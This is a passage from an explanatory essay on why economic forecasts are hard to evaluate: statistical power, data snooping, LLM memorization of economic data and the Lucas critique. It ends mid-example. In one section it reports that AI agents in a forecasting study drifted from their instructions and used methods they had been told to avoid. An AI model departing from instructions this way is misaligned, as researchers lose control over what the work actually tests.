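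Other counts give similar results. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they occurred. According to Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, American professional forecasters raised false alarms only in 1988 and 2022, but they usually recognised a recession after it had begun.

An and colleagues also tried to rank the consensus and IMF forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. The two sets of errors had a correlation above 0.9, which should make a given difference in accuracy easier to detect. But forecasts that similar also tend to be similarly accurate, and there were at most 23 years of data for each country. At a horizon of fifteen months, the consensus was more accurate for 47 countries and the IMF for 16, but the difference was significant in only 17 of the 63.

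### Forecasts of rare events

Instead of a single number, some forecasters give a range, such as one that should contain growth 99 percent of the time. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 99 percent range, the penalty is 200 times the distance from the outcome to the range. If the outcome falls inside two forecasters' ranges, neither is penalized, and their scores differ only because of the widths, which everyone knew in advance.

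Coelho proved in *Comparing tail forecasts* (October 2026) that the effective sample size is the number of exceedances, or outcomes beyond the forecast. Ten thousand forecasts at the 99 percent level provide little more than a hundred exceedances. Separating two forecasters takes about the same number of exceedances however rare the event is, so an event half as likely requires about twice as many forecasts.

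In Coelho's simulations, a test that lets researchers check the result after every outcome needed 126 to 237 exceedances, or outcomes beyond the forecast limit, to tell a flawed interval from an accurate one. A standard test with a fixed sample size needed roughly half as many forecasts. If an economist forecasts the level that outcomes should fall below in one quarter out of twenty, an exceedance occurs about every five years, so sixty of them, about half the lower figure, would take three centuries.

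The Diebold–Mariano test can also mislead when few outcomes fall outside the forecast intervals. Until a crisis arrives, the forecaster with the narrower interval scores slightly better every day, and because that lead is so steady, it looks statistically significant. Coelho simulated 250 forecasts at the 99 percent level from two equally good forecasters, and the test favoured the narrower interval in 12 percent of cases instead of the intended 2.5 percent.

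He found the same bias in forecasts of losses on seven stock indices. In 250-day windows, 18.4 percent of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on all other days, compared with 6.9 percent of those favouring the more cautious one. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, had already concluded that such comparisons need several years of daily data, during which the market may change. Macroeconomists are much worse off because quarterly data give them only four observations a year.

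### Attempts to find more evidence

Pooling data from many countries is the most promising remedy because, as the San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* explains, one country's recent history contains too few recessions for reliable inference. But countries share shocks. Of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues studied, 40 occurred in 2009, so a forecaster who happened to be pessimistic in 2008 would have appeared skilled in 40 countries at once.

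If the loss differentials of *m* countries have an average correlation of *c*, one period of pooled data is equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) independent observations. With *c* = 0.3, 63 countries are equivalent to about 3.2 independent observations, and adding more countries could never raise the figure above about 3.3. Pooling the 63 countries would still shorten a 31-year test to about ten years. But the pooled test compares average accuracy across countries, so a model could come out ahead because it forecasts small emerging economies better, even if it is no better for the United States.

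Monthly data help less than they seem to, because year-ahead forecasts made a month apart overlap even more than those made a quarter apart. If monthly loss differentials have a correlation of 0.5, three monthly observations carry only as much information as one independent quarterly observation, so the extra data add nothing. One-month-ahead forecasts can be checked against twelve separate outcomes a year, but their accuracy is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

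NBER's chronology lists 34 recessions since 1854, but the economy has changed since the earliest ones. Between 1854 and 1919, the average contraction lasted 21.6 months and the average expansion 26.6, so the economy was shrinking about 45 percent of the time. Since 1945, the averages have been 10.3 and 64.2 months, and the share has fallen to about 14 percent. The United States had no central bank for most of the earlier period, and no federal deposit insurance until the 1930s. A model that predicted the panics of the 1890s well may therefore rely on relationships that no longer hold.

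Density forecasts, which give a probability for every possible outcome, provide more evidence per quarter. A common measure is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster assigned to what happened. Suppose two forecasters always give the same central figure, and so have identical MSEs. If the true standard deviation of growth around that figure is 1 percentage point, and one forecaster states it correctly while the other says 2, the power formula gives about 22 quarters. If the other says 1.2, it gives 420 quarters, or 105 years. Density forecasts can therefore reveal a gross misjudgement of risk within a few years, but a moderate one still takes very long to detect. If the forecasters disagree only about disasters, the evidence again depends on the number of exceedances.

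Diebold objects to holding out data when the aim is to compare models, rather than forecasts that somebody actually issued, because a holdout discards observations that a full-sample comparison would use. He points to measures such as the Schwarz criterion, *k* ln *T* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of estimated parameters, *T* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. The model with the lowest value wins, so an extra parameter helps only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the added penalty. This method lets an economist use all of the roughly 320 quarters of American output data since 1947. Diebold is right that holdouts waste data, but the criterion penalizes only the parameters in the final equation and doesn't account for the equations that the economist tried and dropped after looking at the same data.

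### Exchange rates and the no-change forecast

In 1983, Meese and Rogoff tested models that predicted exchange rates from economic fundamentals such as money supplies and interest rates. The models did no better than the simplest forecast available, a random walk without drift, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is.

More than forty years later, the no-change forecast remains hard to beat over short periods. *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* (2026) describes extensive evidence that exchange rates can be predicted at longer horizons, but more scattered successes at short ones. Kilic, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, writes that four decades of research have largely supported the original finding. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed newer predictors and methods whose proponents claimed to have solved the puzzle.

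Machine learning has not reliably changed the result. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) tested four methods that combine decision trees, including random forests and gradient boosting, on the exchange rate between the Canadian and American dollars. None beat the no-change forecast on the Diebold–Mariano test. The models relied mostly on the latest values and recent averages of the rate, so they had learned something close to the no-change forecast.

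Fundamentals may still affect exchange rates in the short run. Suppose a model truly explains 2 percent of the monthly variation in an exchange rate, which could be valuable to a currency trader. Its MSE is then 2 percent lower than that of the no-change forecast, and by the power formula, detecting the difference would take about 1,550 months, or 130 years. The major currencies have floated only since 1973. Even if every month since then could be used for testing and the model were estimated without error, the chance of a significant result would be about 44 percent.

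The choice of naive forecast also affects the outcome. Many economists forecast the average exchange rate over a month and use the previous month's average as their no-change benchmark. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, finds that the rate on the last day of the previous month is a more accurate benchmark for almost all countries and improves predictions of the direction of change by up to 40 percent. A model can therefore beat the weaker benchmark just by using more recent rates.

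The relations between exchange rates and fundamentals also change over time. *A Review of Research on the Unstable Relation Between Exchange Rates* (2026) identifies frequent changes in the best predictors as a likely reason for the models' poor record. Forecasters can respond by estimating their models on recent data only, which adapts faster but gives less precise estimates. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi (2011) note that Meese and Rogoff used estimation windows of 93 observations, while later researchers used windows of 42 to 216. Inoue and Rossi found much stronger evidence of predictability when they searched across many window lengths, using critical values that accounted for the search. Without that adjustment, a researcher who tries many windows and reports the best one will find predictability too often.

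## What goes wrong when many models are tried on the same history?

The best of many models usually looks better than it is, because it scored well partly by luck. Economists have only about 320 quarters of post-war American output data, so they test model after model on the same recessions, and with AI each extra test takes almost no work. Language models add a newer problem, because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to forecast.

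### The best of 661 worthless models

Suppose a researcher takes a model that is no better than its benchmark and divides its average lead over the benchmark by the standard error of that lead. This z-score exceeds 1.96 by luck one time in forty. If the researcher tries twenty such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one z-score exceeds 1.96 is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

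The expected z-score of the best of *N* worthless, independent models is approximately

(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))

where γ is 0.577, *e* is 2.718 and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. With *N* = 661, the number of experiments that AI agents ran in a study described below, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 2.97 and 3.26, and the expected best score is about 3.1. Someone who saw only the winner would think that luck produces such a score one time in a thousand. The expected best rises slowly with the number of models, from 1.5 for ten to 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million.

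In finance, researchers usually report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that return. An investment that beats Treasury bills by 8 percentage points a year with a volatility of 20 points has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, about the long-run figure for the American stock market. Over *T* years, the z-score is about the annual Sharpe ratio times √*T*. The best of 661 useless trading strategies, with a z-score of 3.1 over five years of data, would therefore appear to have an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.1/√5, or about 1.4, which is more than three times the market's.

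The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 661 tests at the 5 percent level, this raises the threshold for the test statistic from 1.96 to 3.96. A test with that threshold needs about three times as much data, by the power formula in the previous section, so the 34-year comparison of two forecasters would take about a century.

### Correcting for the search

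Bonferroni is too strict when many of the models are near-copies of each other. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), White proposed a test that allows for the resemblance. It works as follows:

1. Calculate every model's average lead over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one, using the same periods for every model.
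3. Subtract each model's real average lead from its lead in the artificial history, so that no model has a true advantage there, and note the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest lead is at least as big as the real one.

If 180 of 1,000 artificial histories produce a lead as large as the winning model's, the p-value is 0.18, however impressive that model looked on its own. Near-copies of a model perform similarly in each artificial history, so adding a hundred of them barely changes the result. But the researcher needs a record of every model tried, including those abandoned after a minute, and few economists have kept such a record.

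Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) needs less information. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio SR₀ that the best of *N* worthless strategies would reach, by multiplying the expected best z-score by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. It then calculates the probability that the winner's true ratio is above zero after allowing for that head start:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃SR + ¼(*g*₄ − 1)SR²)]

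Here *T* is the number of returns, SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, and *g*₃ and *g*₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of its returns. Skewness and kurtosis matter because a strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally collapses can have a misleadingly high Sharpe ratio until it collapses.

A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over sixty months has a monthly ratio of 0.58. If it was the only strategy tried and its returns are normally distributed, the formula gives more than 0.999. If it was the best of 661 independent trials, SR₀ is 0.40 a month and the result falls to 0.89, below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the returns also have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the result falls to 0.83. The weak point is *N*, because when trials are correlated, the researcher has to estimate how many independent trials they are equivalent to.

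A third method estimates how often the selection procedure picks a poor model, which Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu call the *probability of backtest overfitting*. They cut the history into an even number of blocks, say sixteen, and take every possible way of choosing eight of them, which gives 12,870 splits. In each split, they find the model that did best on the chosen eight blocks and rank it against the other models on the remaining eight. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which that model ranks below the median. If all the models are worthless, it should be about 50 percent.

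With 320 quarters of output data, each block would last five years and each half would contain about six recessions. All 12,870 splits reuse the same twelve recessions, so the method can reveal when the model that does best on one half does poorly on the other, but it cannot show how that model would perform in an economy unlike the post-war one.

### The dispute over financial factors

Finance researchers have argued longest about how much this matters in practice. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), Harvey, Liu and Zhu catalogued 316 factors that supposedly predict stock returns. A factor is a characteristic such as a company's small size or a recent rise in its share price. Since journals mostly publish successes, researchers had probably tried many more. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that a new factor should need a t-statistic (here much the same as a z-score) above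 3.0 instead of 2.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics were probably false.

The case for a higher threshold depends on how many of the ideas tested are true. Suppose one in ten is true and a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one at a threshold of 1.96. Of 1,000 ideas, 80 true ones and 45 false ones pass, so 36 percent of the discoveries are false. Raising the threshold to 3.0 cuts the false ones to two or three, but it also cuts the true ones to 42, so researchers would lose nearly half of their real discoveries.

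Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen replied in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023) that most factors do replicate. A Bonferroni-style correction treats every additional factor as another chance of a fluke, whereas they treat it as evidence about similar factors. If cheap shares outperform on several measures of cheapness and in dozens of countries, each of those results is less likely to be a fluke. Their Bayesian model starts by assuming that a factor earns nothing beyond compensation for market risk, then pulls its estimated return towards zero and towards those of similar factors. More than four-fifths of the 153 factors still passed, and most also worked in a dataset covering 93 countries.

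The international evidence is the stronger part of the reply because most of the original researchers had searched only American data. But stock markets move together, so the 93 countries are far from independent. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Most well-studied factors can be real, even if some weaken once traders know about them, while a new factor with a t-statistic of 2.1, found after an unrecorded search, is probably not real.

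### An AI search with a complete record

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had AI agents search for a forecasting method and recorded everything they tried. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area output growth into one forecast. The simple average is known to be hard to beat. Diebold and Shin had earlier proposed peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Two settings control how strongly it does each, and Diebold and Shin's best reported results used settings chosen in hindsight. Shin asked the agents for a rule that would choose the settings from past data alone.

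Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, could edit only one script. An evaluator that the agent was forbidden to change ran the script on data from 1999 to 2016, gave it only earlier data at each of 65 forecast dates, and returned the RMSE. The agent kept a change if the error fell and otherwise went back to the previous best version. A log recorded every attempt. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments and kept 149 changes. Shin assembled the holdout, the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had finished.

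The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The p-values come from one-sided Diebold–Mariano tests against the simple average.

| Method | Search sample | Holdout | p-value | Holdout without 2020 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.177 | 0.861 | 0.234 |
| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.127 | 0.739 | 0.108 |
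| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 0.852 | 1.165 | 0.755 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.347 |

All three agents' methods did worse, relative to the simple average, on the holdout than in the search. Run 2 cut the mean squared error by 74 percent on the search sample but by 34 percent on the holdout. The holdout improvement is still large by the standards of economic forecasting, but it is not statistically significant. Shin warns that the tests have low power, because the holdout is short and the errors are correlated over time, and asks readers to treat the p-values as descriptive. Run 2 was also the best of three runs. If all three methods were no better than the simple average and their results were independent, the smallest of the three p-values would be 0.127 or lower about a third of the time.

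Run 3 shows that 36 quarters of data can establish little. Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, and the new output figures differed from the originals by an average of 0.08 percentage points over the search period. With the rebuilt data, Run 3's holdout ratio moved from 1.089, worse than the simple average, to 0.962, slightly better. Shin regards the difference as meaningless.

Because the log is complete, Shin could trace where the gains came from. Run 3's last major addition, a blend with a second method, lowered the error on the search sample but raised it on the holdout, where two earlier versions had roughly matched the simple average. Most of Run 2's holdout advantage came from one step that subtracts 80 percent of the latest forecast error. Without that step, the ratio was 0.990. Run 1 did fairly well on the holdout, even though its method looks like a textbook case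 of overfitting. After trying powers from 2 to 20, it weighted forecasters by the inverse fourteenth power of their errors over just two quarters.

The agents also drifted from their instructions. Shin had told them to focus on choosing peLASSO's two settings and not to combine it with other methods. As the gains ran out, the agent in Run 1 switched to a different way of selecting and weighting forecasters, the agent in Run 2 largely abandoned the settings and ranked forecasters by past accuracy, and the agent in Run 3 stayed closest but added its blend. The instructions were partly responsible, because they also encouraged the agents to combine near-misses and try more radical approaches when stuck. This kind of drift is harder to check by computer than whether an agent edited only one file, because it depends on whether the script is still the kind of model the researcher had in mind.

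The figure of 3.1 for the best of 661 independent models is only an illustration of Shin's case. His trials were adaptive and correlated, since each script usually modified the best one so far. Correlation reduces the bias by making the search equivalent to fewer independent trials. Adaptation can increase it, because an agent that reads its earlier scores can fit quirks of the sample that a fixed list of models would miss. The holdout matters because the size of the bias can't be determined from the number of trials alone.

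### Models that remember the outcomes

The agents' files did not include Shin's holdout data, but Claude Opus 4.6 could have learned about growth in 2017 to 2025 from its training text. Shin therefore calls the holdout a guardrail and not a proof. The corrections for multiple testing don't help here, because they adjust for the number of attempts, and a model trained on text that describes the outcomes could predict them on its first attempt.

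In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much economic data GPT-4o had memorized by giving it the name of a series and a date and asking for the value. The model's training data ended in October 2023.

| Series | Average error, 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
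| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| Output growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

The later period contains only 17 months, and six quarters for output, but the earlier figures still point to recall, because no forecaster predicts unemployment to within 0.03 points for 33 years. Recall was weaker for obscure numbers. For share prices between 2014 and 2023, the average error was 3 percent for the largest companies and 15 percent for the smallest. Macroeconomists are therefore especially exposed to this problem, since newspapers so often repeat their few hundred data points.

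Other models recall past data less completely. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled unemployment and consumer prices fairly accurately back to the Second World War but missed many of the quarterly swings in output growth. It also mixed the first published figures for output with later revisions, even when asked for the first. A backtest can therefore leak information that no forecaster had at the time, even if the model does not remember the exact outcome.

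Many researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with a cutoff of 2010. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, GPT-4o correctly placed output growth above or below 2.5 percent in 98 percent of later quarters. When they repeated the instruction in the question itself, it declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69 percent of the rest. The model might have stopped using what it had learned about those quarters, but it might equally have been imitating someone without that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that such tests can't separate forecasting skill from memory, because both can produce the same answers.

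In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found a way to detect some of the leaks. They gave a model the current interest rate, growth and inflation for a real date, such as May 2005, and asked for a forecast a year ahead. Then they gave it the same figures but said the date was February 2030. Both times, they told the model to use no knowledge from later than three years before the real date. If the model followed this instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match. They ran the test on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three open-weight models they tested failed for all three variables. The gaps between the two sets of forecasts were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

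A model could fail this test merely because it treats 2030 as an unusual year. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by varying the future date and usually found much smaller differences. They also found more direct evidence in a variant with the cutoff set at the forecast date. Given data for August 2008, Qwen3 justified its inflation forecast by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

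### Live forecasts and models with a fixed date

The surest way to rule out remembered answers is to ask about the future. For *ChatMacro* (2026), Alam, Boyle and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for American inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, and later asked it the same question for past dates from 2019 onwards. They compared its estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Its mean squared error was 7.3 times the bank's in the live test, compared with 2.2 times for dates before April 2023, which they took as the end of its training data.

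One backtest answer shows that later data had leaked into the model. Asked to act as a forecaster in May 2021 and predict inflation a year later, the model answered 8.6 percent in 17.5 percent of its responses. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, and the outcome was 8.5 percent.

But the jump from 2.2 to 7.3 probably overstates the effect of memory. The model had no internet access and the question contained no recent data, so in the live test it also lacked current information. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, ran a six-month live test in which models could search the web. GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists on an overall score covering sixteen American indicators. The memory problem therefore makes backtests of language models unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models forecast badly.

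Live tests bring back the long waits described in the previous section. Some researchers have tried to avoid these waits by training models only on text available up to a given date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They had the models rate 61,290 news items as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, then simulated buying shares with good news and selling those with bad news. The annual Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's news was rated by a model trained only on earlier text, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated the news from all the years.

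The bias in this test was real but fairly small, and He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, also judged it modest for stock returns. This is consistent with the findings on macroeconomic data, because a model is far less likely to have memorised one company's return on one day than the unemployment rate in 2009. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a test for whether such memorisation affects a forecast. It treats a contaminated forecast as an uncontaminated one plus γ*L*ε, where ε is the unpredictable part of the outcome, *L* is how strongly the model has memorised that company and period, and γ is how much of the memory reaches the forecast. If γ is positive, the model's apparent skill is greatest where its memory is strongest.

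Other date-limited models have earlier cutoffs than DatedGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes one trained on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing, and *NoLBERT* (2025) describes one trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and researchers cannot remove knowledge of later events from a large model after training it. A good backtest of a small dated model is therefore evidence about that model, but only weak evidence about the much larger models an economist would want to use.

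## Why does a good fit to past data not show what a new policy would do?

A model can forecast well without a lucky search or leaked data and still be wrong about a new policy, because people may behave differently once policy changes. This is the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

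Lucas thought the large models of his day forecast well and would improve. But he objected when economists fed a different path for taxes or the money supply into the same model and treated the output as the effect of the policy.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote such a model as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy and other outside influences, and ε is a random shock. An economist chooses the form of *F* and estimates θ, a list of numbers such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist changes *x* and holds *F* and θ fixed.

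But θ summarises decisions that people made while expecting certain policies. Lucas therefore added a policy rule, *x*ₜ = *G*(*y*ₜ, λ, ηₜ), where λ describes how policy responds to the economy and η is the unpredictable part. For a central bank, λ might include how far it raises interest rates when inflation rises by one point. The model then becomes

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

A new policy rule (λ) changes the path of the policy variables (*x*), and it also changes the parameters that describe how people behave (θ). From data collected under a single policy rule, we can estimate θ only for that rule.

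Forecasters can often ignore this and still make accurate short-term forecasts. Lucas observed that they re-estimated their equations frequently, made little use of data from before 1947, and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors all had the same sign. In effect, they let θ drift. Since people usually adapt to new policies slowly, a forecast that follows the drift can stay accurate for a few quarters, but it does not show where θ will end up under an untried rule.

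### The same households under two policies

Suppose households spend their permanent income, which is the constant income worth as much to them as the income they expect to receive. If they value a dollar next year at *b* dollars today, permanent income is

(1 − *b*)(*y*ₜ + *b*E*y*ₜ₊₁ + *b*²E*y*ₜ₊₂ + …)

where E denotes the income they expect. Suppose also that when income rises above its normal level, a fraction ρ of the gap remains after one year, ρ² after two, and so on. The series then adds up neatly, and an extra dollar of income today raises spending by

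(1 − *b*)/(1 − *b*ρ)

With *b* = 0.95 and ρ = 0.5, the response is 0.05/0.525, or 0.095, so households spend $95 of an extra $1,000. If ρ rises to 0.9, the response is 0.05/0.145, or 0.345, and they spend $345. Their tastes are the same, but they spend more because they expect the extra income to last longer.

Suppose a government replaces brief tax cuts with longer-lasting ones, which raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.9. An economist who fitted an equation to the earlier period would have found a response of 0.095. In this simplified economy, the equation fits that period perfectly and would pass a test on any data held out from it. More data from the period would only make the economist more confident in the estimate. But under the new policy, the equation would underestimate the response by nearly three-quarters.

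Lucas found a similarly large error in estimates of how an investment tax credit affects firms. Hall and Jorgenson had treated each tax change as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy equipment now. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − δ)

where *r* is the cost of capital and δ the annual rate of depreciation. The probability that a credit now in force will continue next year is *p*, and the probability that an absent one will be introduced is *q*. Lucas used *r* = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. If firms never expect a credit but regard it as permanent once it arrives, the expression equals 0.29. If the credit is typically absent for five years and then lasts one year, it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought a more realistic delay in investment would probably reduce the ratio somewhat.

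### The Phillips curve and the 1970s

The Phillips curve is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. By the 1960s, many economists took it to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

In Lucas's account, the pattern arises because sellers see their own prices rise before they know whether all prices have risen. They produce more if they think their own prices have risen relative to others. Output exceeds its trend by *a* × (inflation − expected inflation). Suppose *a* is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 percent, its past average. In a year with 6 percent inflation, output will be 2 percent above trend. A government that aims for 6 percent every year will get the extra output only until people come to expect 6 percent. The slope *a* also depends on policy, because sellers attribute more of a rise in their own prices to general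 inflation when the general price level is volatile.

American inflation reached 12 percent in late 1974 and more than 14 percent in March 1980, while unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975, a combination economists called stagflation. In 1979, Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote that the models of the late 1960s had treated 4 percent inflation as consistent with lasting unemployment of 4 percent, and they called the outcome "econometric failure on a grand scale".

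Economists dispute whether the Lucas critique explains the stagflation of the 1970s. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the critique's advice on model building to Ragnar Frisch, who had criticised Jan Tinbergen's models on similar grounds in 1938. Many Keynesian economists accepted the general point but doubted that changed expectations had caused the stagflation. Lawrence Klein reported that the Wharton model, one of the large forecasting models, produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment after a change in government spending or taxes, but that both rose after a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein used another large model to compare six shocks and found that the energy crisis contributed most. Alan Blinder argued that the Phillips curve fitted well again once economists added oil prices, and that its other coefficients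 had not shifted.

These replies show that oil could have produced much of the stagflation, but they don't rule out Lucas's explanation. Inflation had already risen from below 2 percent in 1965 to almost 6 percent in 1970, three years before the first oil shock. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation. Their prediction deserves more weight than an oil-price term added afterwards. Still, expected inflation and oil prices both rose during the 1970s, so we can't tell from one decade in one country how much each contributed.

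### Structural models can drift too

Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves. A structural model is meant to describe behaviour that stays the same when policy changes, usually by starting from people's preferences and firms' technology, which economists call microfoundations.

The consumption example shows why this is attractive. If *m* is the response that an economist observes in the first period, the theory implies that *b* = (1 − *m*)/(1 − *m*ρ). With *m* = 0.095 and ρ = 0.5, *b* is 0.95. The economist can then keep *b* at 0.95, change ρ to 0.9, and correctly predict a response of 0.345 to a policy that nobody has tried. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use, apply the same idea to a whole economy of households and firms that plan ahead.

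The method depends on the theory being right. Suppose half of all income goes to households that spend whatever they receive. The true response is then 0.548 in the first period and 0.672 in the second. An economist who assumes that everyone plans ahead would infer from the first period that *b* is 0.62 and predict a response of 0.858 in the second. That is 0.19 too high, whereas the old figure of 0.548 would have been only 0.12 too low. If the economist then re-estimated the model on the second period, *b* would rise to 0.83, and the economist might conclude that people had become more patient, although nobody's tastes had changed.

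Real structural models have the same weakness. Hurtado notes in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique* that errors in their specification make their parameters shift after policy changes. For example, many assume that firms have a fixed chance of changing their prices each quarter, but firms would probably change prices more often if inflation were high.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether forward-looking models, which economists had derived from the decisions of households and firms, were more stable than backward-looking ones based only on past data. The most likely break was in 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy. An equation for the Fed's interest rate, fitted to data up to that point, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points before the change and 1.85 afterwards. Some of the forward-looking models were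 less stable than the backward-looking ones, which also fitted the data much better. Deriving a model from the decisions of households and firms therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain stable when policy changes.

### Does the critique matter in practice?

Economists have looked for the effects Lucas described and often failed to find them. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) examined the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no empirical evidence for his critique. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), discounted models with questionable specifications and reported that support for the critique then vanished.

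However, the usual tests might have missed the effects even if they were there. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy in which the critique mattered and applied a common test of whether an equation stays stable when the policy rule changes. In small samples, the test could not detect the problem.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified one reason. In their simulations, the central bank began to respond more strongly to inflation, which changed the coefficients of a backward-looking model but also made its errors much smaller. This hid the shift from the standard test, which assumes that errors are equally large before and after the change. The table shows how often each test detected the shift, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent.

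| Simulated policy change | Equation | Standard test | Test allowing for smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with 82 quarters before and 61 after | Output | 3% | 17% |
| Large, with 82 quarters before and 61 after | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Large, with 150 quarters before and 150 after | Output | 3% | 12% |
| Large, with 150 quarters before and 150 after | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| Smaller | Output | 6% | 16% |
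| Smaller | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

With a realistic amount of data, the standard test hardly did better than chance, so failing to find instability was very weak evidence against Lucas's critique. The better test still missed most of the shifts, and 75 years of data did not help with output.

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, while the adjusted test found breaks in both, which they dated to 1983 and 1981. This fits the Lucas critique, since the Federal Reserve had changed its policy shortly before. But oil prices and financial regulation also changed in those years, so the dates alone can't show that monetary policy caused the breaks. The critique is a sound warning, but how much it matters for a given equation and policy is an empirical question.

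### Building a new rule out of surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy rule without knowing the full structure of the economy. To do this, they need to know how the economy responds to policy shocks, which are departures from the existing rule. A shock can be an immediate surprise or news that the central bank will depart from its rule later.

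The proof assumes that people care about the interest rates they expect but not about why they expect them. If so, a combination of departures from the old rule can have the same effect as a new rule, provided it produces the same expected path of interest rates.

The following example uses invented numbers. A central bank sets its interest rate at 1.5 times inflation, with both measured as departures from normal. After a rise in costs, inflation is 2.1 points above normal this quarter and 1 point above next quarter. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had set its rate at twice inflation. Past data show that

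- a surprise departure of 1 point this quarter lowers inflation by 0.5 points this quarter;
- news of a 1-point departure next quarter lowers inflation by 0.25 points this quarter and 0.5 points next quarter.

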